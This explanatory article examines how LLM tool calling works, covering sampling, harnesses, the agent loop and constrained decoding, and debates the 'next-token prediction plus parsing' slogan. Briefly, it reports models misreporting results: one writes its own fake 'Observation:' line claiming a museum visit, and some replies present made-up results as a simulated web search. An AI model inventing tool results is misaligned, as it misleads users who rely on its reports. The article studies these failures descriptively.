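# Is LLM tool use more than next-token prediction plus output parsing?

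## How a tool call works, from the prompt to the result

A large language model (LLM) is a trained program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. In tool use, also called tool calling or function calling, the model's output triggers other software that searches the web, runs a calculation, edits a file or sends an email. That software then adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

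In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert uses two requests to explain why models need tools. The first is to say who is president today. A model's training text stops at some date, so a correct answer may require a web search. The second is to move every research paper in a downloads folder to a different folder and rename each one to include its date. This requires access to the computer's file commands, because generating text doesn't by itself move a file. Lambert describes a present-day LLM product as a combination of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the tools, and a software loop around both. It helps to call only the trained function "the model" and the whole product "the system".

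### Tokens and sampling

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token has its own number, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. The two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Nearly all of these tokens stand for pieces of ordinary text. A few are special tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a message or the end of a tool call.

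The model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution. Its input is the context, meaning all the tokens that precede the one to come. For a context x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

for every token in the vocabulary. With gpt-oss that makes 201,088 numbers, which add up to one. A separate and much simpler piece of software, the sampler, draws one token at random in proportion to those numbers and adds it to the end of the context. Then the model runs again on the context that is now one token longer. The cycle goes on until the sampler draws a token that the software treats as a stop sign. Engineers call this operation next-token prediction, and they use the same phrase for the training objective of matching the next token in existing text.

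A long output is many such draws in a row, so its probability is a product. For an output y₁, …, yₘ after a context c,

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A tool call is one of these outputs. It has a certain probability in a given context, and one run may produce a call while another from the same context does not. Developers can reduce this variation by making the sampler favour likely tokens. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends settings that leave the model's distribution unchanged (Mavrin, 2026, *In harmony with gpt-oss*).

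The model stores nothing between runs. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a 2026 blog post that constructs a small agent from scratch, shows this with a chatbot that sends the model only the user's latest line. The user types that their shirt is blue and then asks what colour it is, and the reply is that the model cannot see what the user is wearing. The post then changes the program to keep a list of all messages from both sides and send the whole list each time, after which the reply is correct. The chatbot's apparent memory of the conversation is a list kept by an ordinary program, and the model processes that list afresh on every request.

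### The harness and the tool definition

That ordinary program is the harness, the software that builds the model's context, reads its output, runs tools and returns their results. With a commercial model, part of this work happens on the developer's machine and part on the provider's servers. Some engineers use "harness" only for the developer's side, but the server-side code that assembles prompts and interprets output is ordinary software too, so it belongs with the harness when the question is what the model itself does.

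A call begins with a tool definition, which the developer writes. It gives the tool's name, a description in plain language, and the format of its arguments, usually in JSON, a text notation for data with named fields. A minimal definition of a weather tool could look like this:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Get the weather at a location.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
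                "required": ["location"]}}
```

The harness turns the tool definition into tokens and places them in the context, ahead of the user's question. Nothing in the definition connects the model to a weather service. OpenAI says in its function-calling guide that it injects the definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the prompt, "in a syntax the model has been trained on". They therefore take up room in the context like any other text, and OpenAI bills for them as input. It suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

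The syntax varies by model. Educated Guesswork modified Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, to print what the models receive. For a model from Mistral, Ollama put the developer's JSON definitions more or less unchanged between markers that open and close a list of available tools. For gpt-oss, it rewrote the same definitions in a notation resembling the programming language TypeScript, with the descriptions as comments.

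The tool definition is part of the context, so it changes the distribution from which the sampler draws. Mavrin measured this effect in gpt-oss. Given a prompt that invited exploration of a code repository, the model tried to call a directory-listing tool in 29.4% of samples with no tool definitions, and in 98.6% with the definition in the system message. For a search tool, the rate rose from 3.8% to 58.8%. The rates without definitions were above zero because training had already left the model with a tendency to call these particular tools. When Mavrin instead put the definitions in the developer message, a lower-ranking block of instructions where OpenAI's documentation places them, the model did not call the tools reliably.

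By default, the model's output determines whether a tool is called. A developer can override this with a setting OpenAI calls tool choice, which can require at least one call, require a call to a named function, or prevent calls.

### One call in raw tokens

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a message format called harmony, which uses special tokens to mark where a message starts, where its content starts and where it ends. Every message from the model also carries a channel label that indicates its intended audience: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls, and "final" for the answer to the user. OpenAI publishes a library that converts messages into harmony tokens and the model's tokens back into messages. Developers who use gpt-oss through a hosting service never handle the format, because the service does both conversions.

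A contributor to a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, posted the raw output of gpt-oss-120b for one tool call. The context contained a weather tool with one argument, an instruction to announce the plan before using any tool, and a question about the weather in Tokyo. The model generated three messages in one continuous run of tokens. The first contained reasoning, the second was a notice to the user that a call was coming, and the third was the call. The table shows the third message in order, next to the JSON fields a developer would receive for it. Special tokens are described in words.

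| Raw output of the model, in order | JSON that the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message, then `assistant` | `"role": "assistant"` |
| Marker for the channel, then `commentary` | No field of its own |
| `to=functions.get_weather` | `"name": "get_weather"` |
| Marker for the content type, then `json` | No field of its own |
| Marker that opens the content, then `{"location": "Tokyo"}` | `"arguments": "{\"location\": \"Tokyo\"}"` |
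| Marker that ends a tool call | `"finish_reason": "tool_calls"` |
| Nothing | `"id"`: a label that the server makes up |

The right-hand column follows the layout of a server response in another Hugging Face thread, where the user asked about the weather in San Francisco and Japan. The prompt for that request was 137 tokens, including the tool definition, and the output was 78 tokens, including the reasoning. The label in the last row is not part of the model's output. The server adds it so that the harness can later match a result to its call. The arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the developer's code has to parse before it can use the values.

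The marker that ends the call is an ordinary token in the vocabulary, number 200012, and the sampler draws it like any other. It ends the output only because the surrounding software includes it in a list of stop tokens. The contributor who posted the Tokyo call noticed that the model's published configuration file lacked this number. Without it, the model kept generating past the end of the call and, in that user's words, "kind of goes off the rails". A user in the other thread posted an example in which the task was to compute the electrical resistance of a copper wire and an aluminium wire. With no stop after the first call, the model produced a second call, for aluminium, and then began to explain the resistance of a wire, although no tool had run. Two developers who removed the marker from the stop list to get several calls out of one response reported that their tests often filled the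 entire context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once.

Once sampling stops, the harness interprets the generated tokens. Mavrin's harness for gpt-oss reads the tool's name from the message's recipient field, parses the JSON arguments, and runs the tool in a sandboxed container, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do. It then appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool". If the call is malformed, the harness queries the model again, up to ten times. Many commercial systems prevent one class of these errors with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format.

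The model samples the arguments the same way it samples the rest of the call, and the user may never have supplied them. Educated Guesswork gave a small Mistral model a tool for reading a room's temperature and prompted it to find the current temperature without naming a room. In some runs the model called the tool with "living room" as the location, and in others it produced a question about which room the user meant.

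A tool normally returns a string. OpenAI lets the developer choose its format, which can be JSON, an error code or a plain sentence. The harness converts the string into tokens, wraps them in the markers that identify a tool message, and adds them to the context. The model receives no other information about what the tool did. In Educated Guesswork's program, the temperature tool had no thermometer and always returned the number 25, and the model reported 25°C. A second tool, for turning on the heating, had no heater and at first returned an empty string. After calling it, the model wrote that it had no access to external devices and gave the user general advice on thermostats. When the author changed the tool to return a sentence confirming that the heat was on, the model reported that it had turned on the heat.

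### The same steps in a coding agent

A weather question needs one call, but a programming task can need a hundred or more, which the harness chains by repeating the same procedure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

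Codex first assembles a request with three main parts. The first holds general instructions for the model in use. The second defines the tools, which include a web search, a tool for updating a task plan, and `shell`, which runs a command on the user's computer. The third is the input, a list of items that includes the folders the agent may write to, the current folder, the user's command-line program, and finally the user's message. OpenAI's server combines these parts into a single prompt and samples the model. In that prompt, a system message, the tools and the instructions come before the input.

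In Bolin's example, the output contains a piece of reasoning and a `function_call` item. The `function_call` item has the name `shell`, an identifier called `call_id`, and arguments that contain the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. On Unix-like systems, `cat` prints the contents of a file. Codex, rather than the model, runs the command. It then creates a `function_call_output` item with the same `call_id` and the printed text, here the opening lines of the README. Codex adds all three items to the end of the input and sends the entire request again.

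The new prompt therefore begins with the old prompt, token for token. If P₀ is the first prompt, y₀ the model's output and r₀ the tool result, then the second prompt is

P₁ = P₀ + y₀ + r₀,

where the plus sign means joining end to end. Of these pieces, only y₀ came out of the model. When the model runs on P₁ it has its own earlier call in the context, followed by text from outside, and it continues from there as from any other sequence.

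OpenAI deliberately keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix because this saves a lot of computation. Suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens, each round adds 1,000, and the task takes 100 rounds. A server that processed every prompt from the beginning would process about 5.95 million tokens, while one that stored its work on the prefix would process only the new tokens, 109,000 in total. The saving disappears if anything changes near the start of the prompt. Codex once had a bug that listed certain tools in an inconsistent order, which made the stored work useless. For the same reason, when the user switches to another folder mid-conversation, Codex appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one.

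A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but the context window is finite. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them, and the model continues from that list.

Bolin's example ends when the model produces a message reporting that it has added the diagram, with no tool call attached. Codex displays the message to the user and waits. By then, the diagram is already in a file on the user's computer.

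### The agent loop

The cycle of sampling the model, running any tool it calls, appending the result and sampling again is the agent loop. Stripped of error handling, it fits in nine lines:

```
context = render(instructions, tool_definitions, request)   # harness
while True:                                                 # harness
    output = sample(model, context, stop_tokens)            # MODEL
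    context = context + output                              # harness
    if not has_tool_call(output):                           # harness
        return final_answer(output)                         # harness
    name, arguments = parse(output)                         # harness
    result = tools[name](arguments)                         # harness
    context = context + render(result)                      # harness
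```

The model runs only on the third line. There, it computes the probabilities, while the sampler draws each token and checks it against the stop tokens. Working harnesses add a good deal to the other eight lines. Mavrin's harness ends the run when the context window overflows or the agent exceeds its step limit. Codex confines its own `shell` tool to a sandbox and can ask the user for permission before running a command. It doesn't apply these protections to tools the user has connected from elsewhere, so those tools have to supply their own. Still, the core is small, and the complete agent in Educated Guesswork's post is less than 350 lines long.

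The division of labour also lets developers connect a model to a service that did not exist when the model was trained. Many such services now use the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets a service publish its own tool definitions. The harness collects these definitions, adds them to the others in the context, and forwards each call to the right service. Educated Guesswork points out that the model needs no knowledge of the protocol for this. If a protocol with a completely different syntax replaced it, developers would rewrite the harness without changing the model.

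Training, by contrast, has fixed the syntax on the model's side of the harness. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. Lambert describes training for tool use as teaching the model to behave predictably in this altered flow of tokens, so that it learns when to produce a call, how to write the arguments, and how to continue after a result appears. Developers train the model with example transcripts and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its attempts turn out.

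The model only samples tokens. Ordinary software parses the tool call, runs it and returns the result. Is there anything more to LLM tool use than next-token prediction plus output parsing?

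## What "just next-token prediction plus parsing" can mean

Several people who explain this machinery to other programmers say that tool use is no more than next-token prediction plus parsing. *What Makes Modern Day LLMs Agentic* (Arora, 2025) gives the most detailed demonstration. Arora asked a very small open model, Qwen3 0.6B, for the current temperature in Paris. With no tools in the context, the model generated a reply that it had no real-time weather data. When Arora added two tool definitions to the prompt and kept the question the same, the model produced a tag that opens a tool call, followed by JSON with the name of a temperature function. Both runs used the same kind of sampling loop that Arora had used in 2020 to explain GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Arora concludes that the model predicts tokens that form a call rather than "calling" a function, and that it learned this pattern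 in training just as it learned to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

Matt Pocock runs AI Hero, a site that teaches programmers to build with AI, and writes its dictionary of terms. In the entry *Next-token prediction*, Pocock imagines someone asking how an agent "decides" to call a tool. The answer is "It doesn't", because "it's next-token prediction all the way down" and the call is only a structured string that the harness parses. In the entry *Model*, Pocock defines a model as something that does next-token prediction "and nothing else". The security researcher Can Bölük (2026) writes in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling* that a language model "computes one thing" and that programmers should delete the phrase "the model decided to call a tool" from their vocabulary. Bölük adds that user turns and system prompts don't exist either, only delimiters in one long sequence.

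### The argument in premises

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's only output is a probability distribution over the next token.
2. A tool call is a string of tokens drawn from such distributions.
3. Software other than the model reads the string and runs the tool.
4. Therefore, tool use is nothing more than next-token prediction plus output parsing.

The premises are true of gpt-oss and Codex, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises describe what each component does and the conclusion is about the whole process. It would follow only if we also assumed that a process is nothing more than the listed parts. That assumption is false if the list is incomplete, or if the parts together do something that none of them does alone. For example, a thermometer and a heater connected by a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, though neither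 can do so alone.

"Next-token prediction plus parsing" is an incomplete description of tool use. "Prediction" covers what the model does, and "parsing" covers how the harness reads the call. Pocock's entry *Tool call* divides the process into five steps, and neither term covers the last two, which are execution and the return of the result.

Tool use also depends on running the command and adding its result to the context. If Codex were asked to add a diagram to a README file and stopped after parsing, it would have a tool name and a command, but the README would not change. If Codex ran every command but never added the results to the context, the file might change, but the model would continue without the contents of the README or any sign that the edit had worked. Something similar happened when a heating tool built by Educated Guesswork returned an empty string and the model then replied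 that it had no access to any device.

Pocock's dictionary also accounts for execution. In one example, an agent reports running some tests, but no file has changed. Pocock advises checking whether the agent emitted a tool call at all. Even if it did, "if the harness didn't execute it, nothing happened."

A defender of the argument can repair the list by adding the missing steps. Peregian Digital Hub's *How AI agents work*, an explainer for non-experts, gives the formula "prediction, plus tools, plus a loop". This longer list is accurate but much less deflationary, because a tool can be almost anything, from a calculator to a command line through which the model can install more software. The formula therefore puts no limit on what the system can do, and Peregian Digital Hub grants that tools let a system do more than prediction alone can.

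The slogan is most useful for correcting the mistaken idea that a model operates other software by itself. Used more broadly, it conflates at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Five claims in one phrase

The implementation claim is that the model takes part in a tool call only by emitting tokens. A model with another output channel would refute it, such as one whose internal state triggered a web search with no text in between. In the Tokyo weather call, gpt-oss contributed only tokens. The word "next" doesn't fit every language model, though. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that diffusion language models, a less common design, don't output their tokens in sequence. A tool call from such a model would still be text, but the sampling loop would be different.

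The training claim is that developers trained the model only to predict existing text. The model's output alone can't show whether this is true. Garrin McGoldrick, quoted by Downes, illustrates this with two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move most likely to win, and learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second program a next-move predictor. Evidence against the training claim would have to be a training stage that scores the model on how a whole attempt turned out, rather than on whether each token matches a text.

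Bölük largely accepts that such training takes place and that it "shoves probability mass toward the tool channel". Anthropic reports in its developer documentation, *How tool use works*, that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain tool formats. That description is weaker evidence, because it would also fit a model that learned to imitate transcripts of those runs.

One reply is that later training changes little. A commenter on The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column against the next-token slogan, argued that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all the information in an LLM comes from the base model, the product of the first training stage. This could be true, but it would not make the training claim true, because that claim depends on what developers later rewarded the model for, not on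 where its information came from.

The ability claim is that tools add nothing to what the system can do. Comparing one model's performance on the same tasks with and without tools could refute it. Arora's Paris demonstration is a small example of this comparison. With a tool, the model went from having no answer to reporting 22°C, although the function had no weather data and always returned 22. This shows that a value from outside the model can reach the answer, but not that the answer was right.

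A better test uses a working tool and answers that someone can check. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, which gave an older OpenAI model access to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while LLMs without such tools scored 0.00 to 0.44. The comparison spans several models, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. When the task is an action, the need for a tool is clear without a benchmark. Anthropic tells developers that a model can describe sending an email or writing a file but needs a tool to do either.

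The choice claim is that nothing in the model amounts to choosing a tool. Bölük's advice about vocabulary and Pocock's "It doesn't" both fall under this claim. The text of a call can't count against it, since both sides expect that text to name a tool. Evidence against the claim would have to be a state inside the model that forms before the call, depends on whether the request needs a tool, and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it. Two papers report findings of this general kind. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes reading the need for a tool from a model's internal states before it generates anything, and *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces whether a model calls a tool to a localised pattern of activity.

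The sampler complicates the matter because the model supplies only the probabilities, and the sampler then picks each token. In Mavrin's test of the directory-listing tool, gpt-oss tried to call it almost every time, so the model's computation had nearly determined the outcome before sampling. With the search tool, the outcome of any single run depended heavily on chance.

Some people would not accept any internal measurement as evidence that a model chooses. Peregian Digital Hub holds that the model doesn't know, understand or intend anything. If choosing requires intention, a measurement can't settle whether the model chooses until the two sides agree on what intention is.

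The explanation claim is that describing the system in terms of tokens explains its behaviour. Such descriptions do explain some behaviour. Pocock uses the sampling step to explain why the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. Bölük uses the format of the token stream to explain why models operated a simulated keypad better through some interfaces than others.

Behaviour that stays the same while the tokens change would count against a purely token-level account. Suppose a developer renames a search tool and replaces its JSON format with another notation, and the model still searches for recent news and still answers simple sums directly. The explanation "it searches when it lacks the information" covers both versions. A token-level account has to give a different string for each and leaves out what they have in common.

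Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the slogan "a confusion of levels", and supports this with research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents features of the task, such as the number of characters so far, as spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating the spirals. Saying that Claude predicts the next token describes its task but not how it does the task.

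Someone can accept some of the five claims and reject others. Arora and Pocock both use the slogan and agree completely about implementation. But Arora writes that LLMs can't execute a call and "can only decide which tool to call", while Pocock denies that the agent decides anything. The table compares their statements with those of Bölük and Anthropic.

| Deflationary claim | Arora | Pocock | Bölük | Anthropic |
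|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation: the model only emits tokens | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Training: developers trained it only to predict existing text | No clear view | No clear view | Rejects | No clear view |
| Ability: tools add nothing | Rejects | Rejects | No clear view | Rejects |
| Choice: nothing in the model amounts to choosing a tool | Rejects, in wording at least | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
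| Explanation: tokens explain the behaviour | Accepts | Accepts for hallucination and variation between runs | Accepts for differences between interfaces | No clear view |

All four accept the implementation claim, and none defends the ability claim. Arora says that tool calling is what lets an LLM act on a user's behalf, and Pocock says that a model can't do anything agentic until it has a harness. Evidence that a call consists of tokens therefore does not resolve most of the disagreement.

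### Counting the harness as part of the LLM

Lambert accepts the first premise, writing that "The model's only power is emitting tokens". But Lambert defines today's LLM as the weights, tools and harness together, so under this definition the LLM also executes tool calls and returns their results. One practical reason for the definition is that the same weights behave very differently in different harnesses, so a benchmark score measures the combination.

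This definition doesn't refute the deflationary claim by itself. Whether "LLM" is defined broadly or narrowly, the facts about the weights stay the same and execution still matters. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using separate terms in the equation "Agent = Model + Harness". In those terms, someone can hold both that the model only predicts tokens and that the agent does much more.

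Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of relying on LLMs alone, takes roughly this position. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and credits its success to the rule-based software around the model. His evidence is leaked source code, which includes a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points. He considers a pure LLM too erratic to trust with work that has to follow a pattern exactly, and he sees calling code as handing an important part of the job to a different kind of AI. His low opinion of the model is thus one reason he thinks tools and a harness add so much.

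## Whether a tool call is only text

The implementation claim, the narrowest reading of the slogan, is that a model contributes only tokens to a tool call. This claim is easy to check in an early system, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), because only ordinary text passed between the model and the tools. *ReAct* connected PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to Wikipedia without training it any further.

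### Calls as lines of text

For one set of questions, the prompt held six handwritten examples in which lines labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Observation" alternate. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The first action is `Search[Colorado orogeny]`, which returns the opening of the Wikipedia article. That opening doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next action is `Lookup[eastern sector]`, which returns the next sentence on the page containing those words. Two more searches lead to the High Plains of the United States, and the example ends with `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]`. When a new question followed these examples, the model continued in the same format, and software carried out the actions it wrote.

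Yao and colleagues count an agent's thoughts as actions too, so their agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of ordinary actions and L is the space of all language. An action from A goes to the outside world and returns an observation, while a thought from L only lengthens the context. The model samples both in the same way. A search differs from a thought because the software responds to a search but not to a thought.

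The software can be just a few dozen lines of code, as in Willison's *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* (March 2023), which uses an OpenAI chat model. Willison prompts the model to write a line such as `Action: wikipedia: England`, then the word PAUSE. The program uses one regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to find lines that start with "Action:", followed by a tool name and an input. It runs the tool named in the first match and sends the result back to the model as a message starting with "Observation:".

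This program doesn't enforce the format. The word PAUSE doesn't stop the sampler, so the program relies on the model to end its output there. The model can also write its own "Observation:" line, and it did in one of Willison's examples. Asked whether Willison had been to Madagascar, it called a tool that returned a blog post in which he mentioned adding a pirate museum in Antananarivo to a website about small museums. The model began its next output with a second "Observation:" line, in which it wrote that he had visited the museum. Both lines have the same label in the transcript, although only the first came from a tool.

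### Special tokens and constrained decoding

Special tokens remove some of this ambiguity. The marker that ends a call in gpt-oss has its own number in the vocabulary, so the harness can look for that number instead of searching the text for a word. Special tokens also make some arguments easier to write. According to *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, a special token closes an argument in Claude's format, so the model can write the argument as a plain string without escaping any characters. But the model still samples these markers like other tokens, and can omit or misplace them.

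Constrained decoding prevents such errors by changing the probabilities before the sampler draws. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the procedure. At each step, a program takes the output so far, tries every token in the vocabulary as its continuation, and records a 1 if the token is allowed and a 0 if it isn't. This list of ones and zeros is the mask. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and m(v) is the token's entry in the mask, the sampler draws from

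p′(v) = m(v) p(v) / Σᵤ m(u) p(u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Forbidden tokens get probability zero, and dividing by the sum rescales the others so that they add up to one again.

*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule for the mask. The mask allows a token if the text so far, followed by that token, can be continued into a complete string that fits the grammar. It allows an end-of-output token only if the text is already complete. The mask therefore forbids a closing brace while a required key is missing, even though a closing brace is a valid JSON token.

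Suppose a file-editing tool takes an object with exactly two keys, `oldText` and `newText`, and the model has just finished writing the value of `newText`. It can now close the object or write a comma and begin another key. The table uses invented probabilities to compare a mask that enforces only valid JSON with one that also enforces the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments.

| Next token | Model's probability | With a mask for valid JSON | With a mask for the schema |
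|---|---|---|---|
| `}`, which closes the object | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| A space | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| `,`, which begins another key | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A third key would still be valid JSON, so the first mask changes nothing and one call in five goes wrong. The second mask removes the comma, leaving probabilities that add up to 0.80. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.90 for the brace (0.72 / 0.80) and 0.10 for the space (0.08 / 0.80).

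The software usually edits the logits, the raw scores that the model computes before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so it gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the mask rules out invalid tokens, while methods that only shift probabilities, such as prompt instructions, can only make them unlikely. The paper measures how much freedom a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A step with one allowed token contributes 0 bits, and the step in the table, with two, contributes 1. In free text, gpt-oss could choose among all 201,088 tokens, which is about 17.6 bits per token. The mask can fix the braces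 and key names of an edit while leaving the replacement text almost entirely to the model.

Providers offer constrained decoding for tool calls as "strict mode". OpenAI recommends that developers always turn it on, and describes calls without it as "best effort". Strict mode requires a schema that forbids additional properties and marks every field as required, so developers have to define an optional field as a required one that may be empty. OpenAI also accepts custom grammars for tools that take free text, but warns that a complicated grammar can push a model into long, repetitive output that follows the grammar but has the wrong meaning.

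Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, measured how much a mask can help. On a public benchmark of function calling, an older open model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced arguments that fit the schema in 52% of cases without the mask and 100% with it. Its rate of correct calls rose from 46% to 86%. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 78% with the mask, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model without it. Most of the large model's unmasked failures were evidently failures to fit the schema. The 14% of calls that were still wrong with the mask did fit the schema, which can happen when a call names the wrong tool or the wrong city.

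In constrained decoding, a parser works between the model and the sampler at every token, rather than reading the text after the model has finished, as the phrase "output parsing" suggests. In the example, the model gives the comma a probability of 0.20, but the system never emits it. The call still consists only of tokens, but they are no longer sampled from the model's own distribution.

A mask can stop a model from calling tools entirely. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated a business system that enabled tools and also required the model's reply to follow a JSON schema. All six open-weight models in the experiment called a tool in every session when only tools were enabled, but none did in any session when the schema was added. In the software they traced, the mask enforced the schema from the first token of the reply. Models in the Qwen family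 open a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, and the sampler could not draw an angle bracket because the JSON grammar did not allow one.

Setting tool choice to "required" made no difference. Further training didn't help either, because training changes the model's probabilities and the mask applies after the model has computed them. Some replies contained a field indicating that a search was needed, but no search followed. Others contained made-up results labelled as a simulated web search. The call rate returned to 100% when the developers split the work into two passes, the first with tools but no schema and the second with the schema but no tools. The experiment used only five rounds per condition, and the team traced the mask only for Qwen's format, so the cause in the other models is an inference. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model tested, called tools in every condition that offered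 them.

### Invented keys in Pi's edit tool

Many harnesses run without strict mode and check the arguments afterwards. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) described a failure in one of them, the coding harness Pi. Its edit tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each an object with the keys `oldText` and `newText`. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added a key that isn't in the schema. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake.

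The keys varied from one attempt to the next. Ronacher's list includes `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls he inspected, the text to replace and the replacement were correct to the last byte, and the extra key came after them. At that point the model either closes the object or begins another key, which is the choice in the table above. Ronacher notes that this choice comes at the end of a string that can be several hundred tokens long, and considers it the most uncertain point in the call.

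The problem appeared in longer sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a fault, but not when a fresh session began with a request to edit a file. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning (its thinking blocks) from the history halved the failure rate. He saw no failures with strict mode on.

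Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, has an edit tool with a flat list of arguments: a path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag. Its published code is hard to read, but Ronacher found that it accepts alternative names for arguments, repairs broken characters and silently drops unknown keys. If Anthropic trained the newer models in such a harness, a call with a stray key would still have completed the edit and been rewarded, so training would have done little to discourage stray keys. He also guesses that training made the models likely to add one optional field after an edit. Pi's format has no such field, so the model would sample a plausible name each time.

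This would explain why the names vary and why newer models do worse than older ones. It doesn't by itself explain why removing the thinking blocks halves the failures. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the main premise, because the training environments and Claude Code's source code aren't public. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one in a forgiving harness and one in a strict one, and then give both Pi's tool. Willison (2026) also treats the explanation as a theory, and asks whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and use whichever suits the model. OpenAI's Codex uses a different mechanism to edit files, and OpenAI says it trained its models to use it. Ronacher saw no such regression in the Codex models he tested.

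Whatever the cause, the case supports the implementation claim. In ordinary code, the language itself usually raises an error when a programmer calls a function with an unknown argument. Without strict mode, nothing stops a model from writing such an argument, and training and context only make it likely that its arguments will follow the schema. The result also depends on the program that reads the text. Pi rejected an edit because of one extra key, but a harness that drops unknown keys would have carried it out.

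### Calls without the usual format

If a call is only text that a harness can read, it shouldn't need JSON or special tokens. Bölük tested this in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling* with a simulated door. The model has to find a five-digit code within 24 turns. It can compare a digit with the one at a given position and learn whether it is too low, right or too high, and it loses after two wrong guesses at the full code. Searching all five positions by halving the range takes about 17 comparisons. Bölük offered the same task through five interfaces:

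| Interface | How the model makes a comparison |
|---|---|
| Naive | One position and one digit per tool call |
| Batch | A list of objects, each with a position and a digit |
| Exec | A list of packed numbers, where 27 means position 2, digit 7 |
| Vector | A full five-digit code, with a result for every position |
| Emoji | No tools at all: the model replies with text such as 🔍2=7 |

Bölük ranks the emoji interface first and the naive one last. A smaller model, Luna, opened the door in 7 of 10 runs with the exec interface. Anthropic's larger Opus model did so in 9 of 10 with the batch interface, failing once because it sent a reply without a call. One tool interface matched the emoji interface's 10 of 10 with Opus but used two to three times as many tokens. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 9 successes from 10, so the difference in tokens is the more reliable result.

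Bölük's explanation is that each layer of format gives the model another chance to make a mistake. A plain number or string can go directly between two markers, but a list of objects must also be valid JSON. Even if only one call in a thousand is malformed, an agent that makes a thousand calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Bölük doesn't recommend emoji for real products and prefers the built-in format once there are ten tools instead of two.

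Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, compared formats on a larger scale. They gave ten models messages to two imaginary services, the customer desk of a music venue and a mental health assistant, each with seven or eight tools. In one condition, the models used their built-in tool calling. In the other, they wrote their thinking, then listed every tool by name with YES or NO beside it. A parser found the tools marked YES, and a separate step was to write the reply. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Over 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1% with built-in calls and 87.5% with the written list.

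All ten models did better with the list, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 rose from 86% to 92%, while Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek R1 reached 94% with no built-in tool calling, so a model evidently doesn't need a native call format to pick tools well in plain English.

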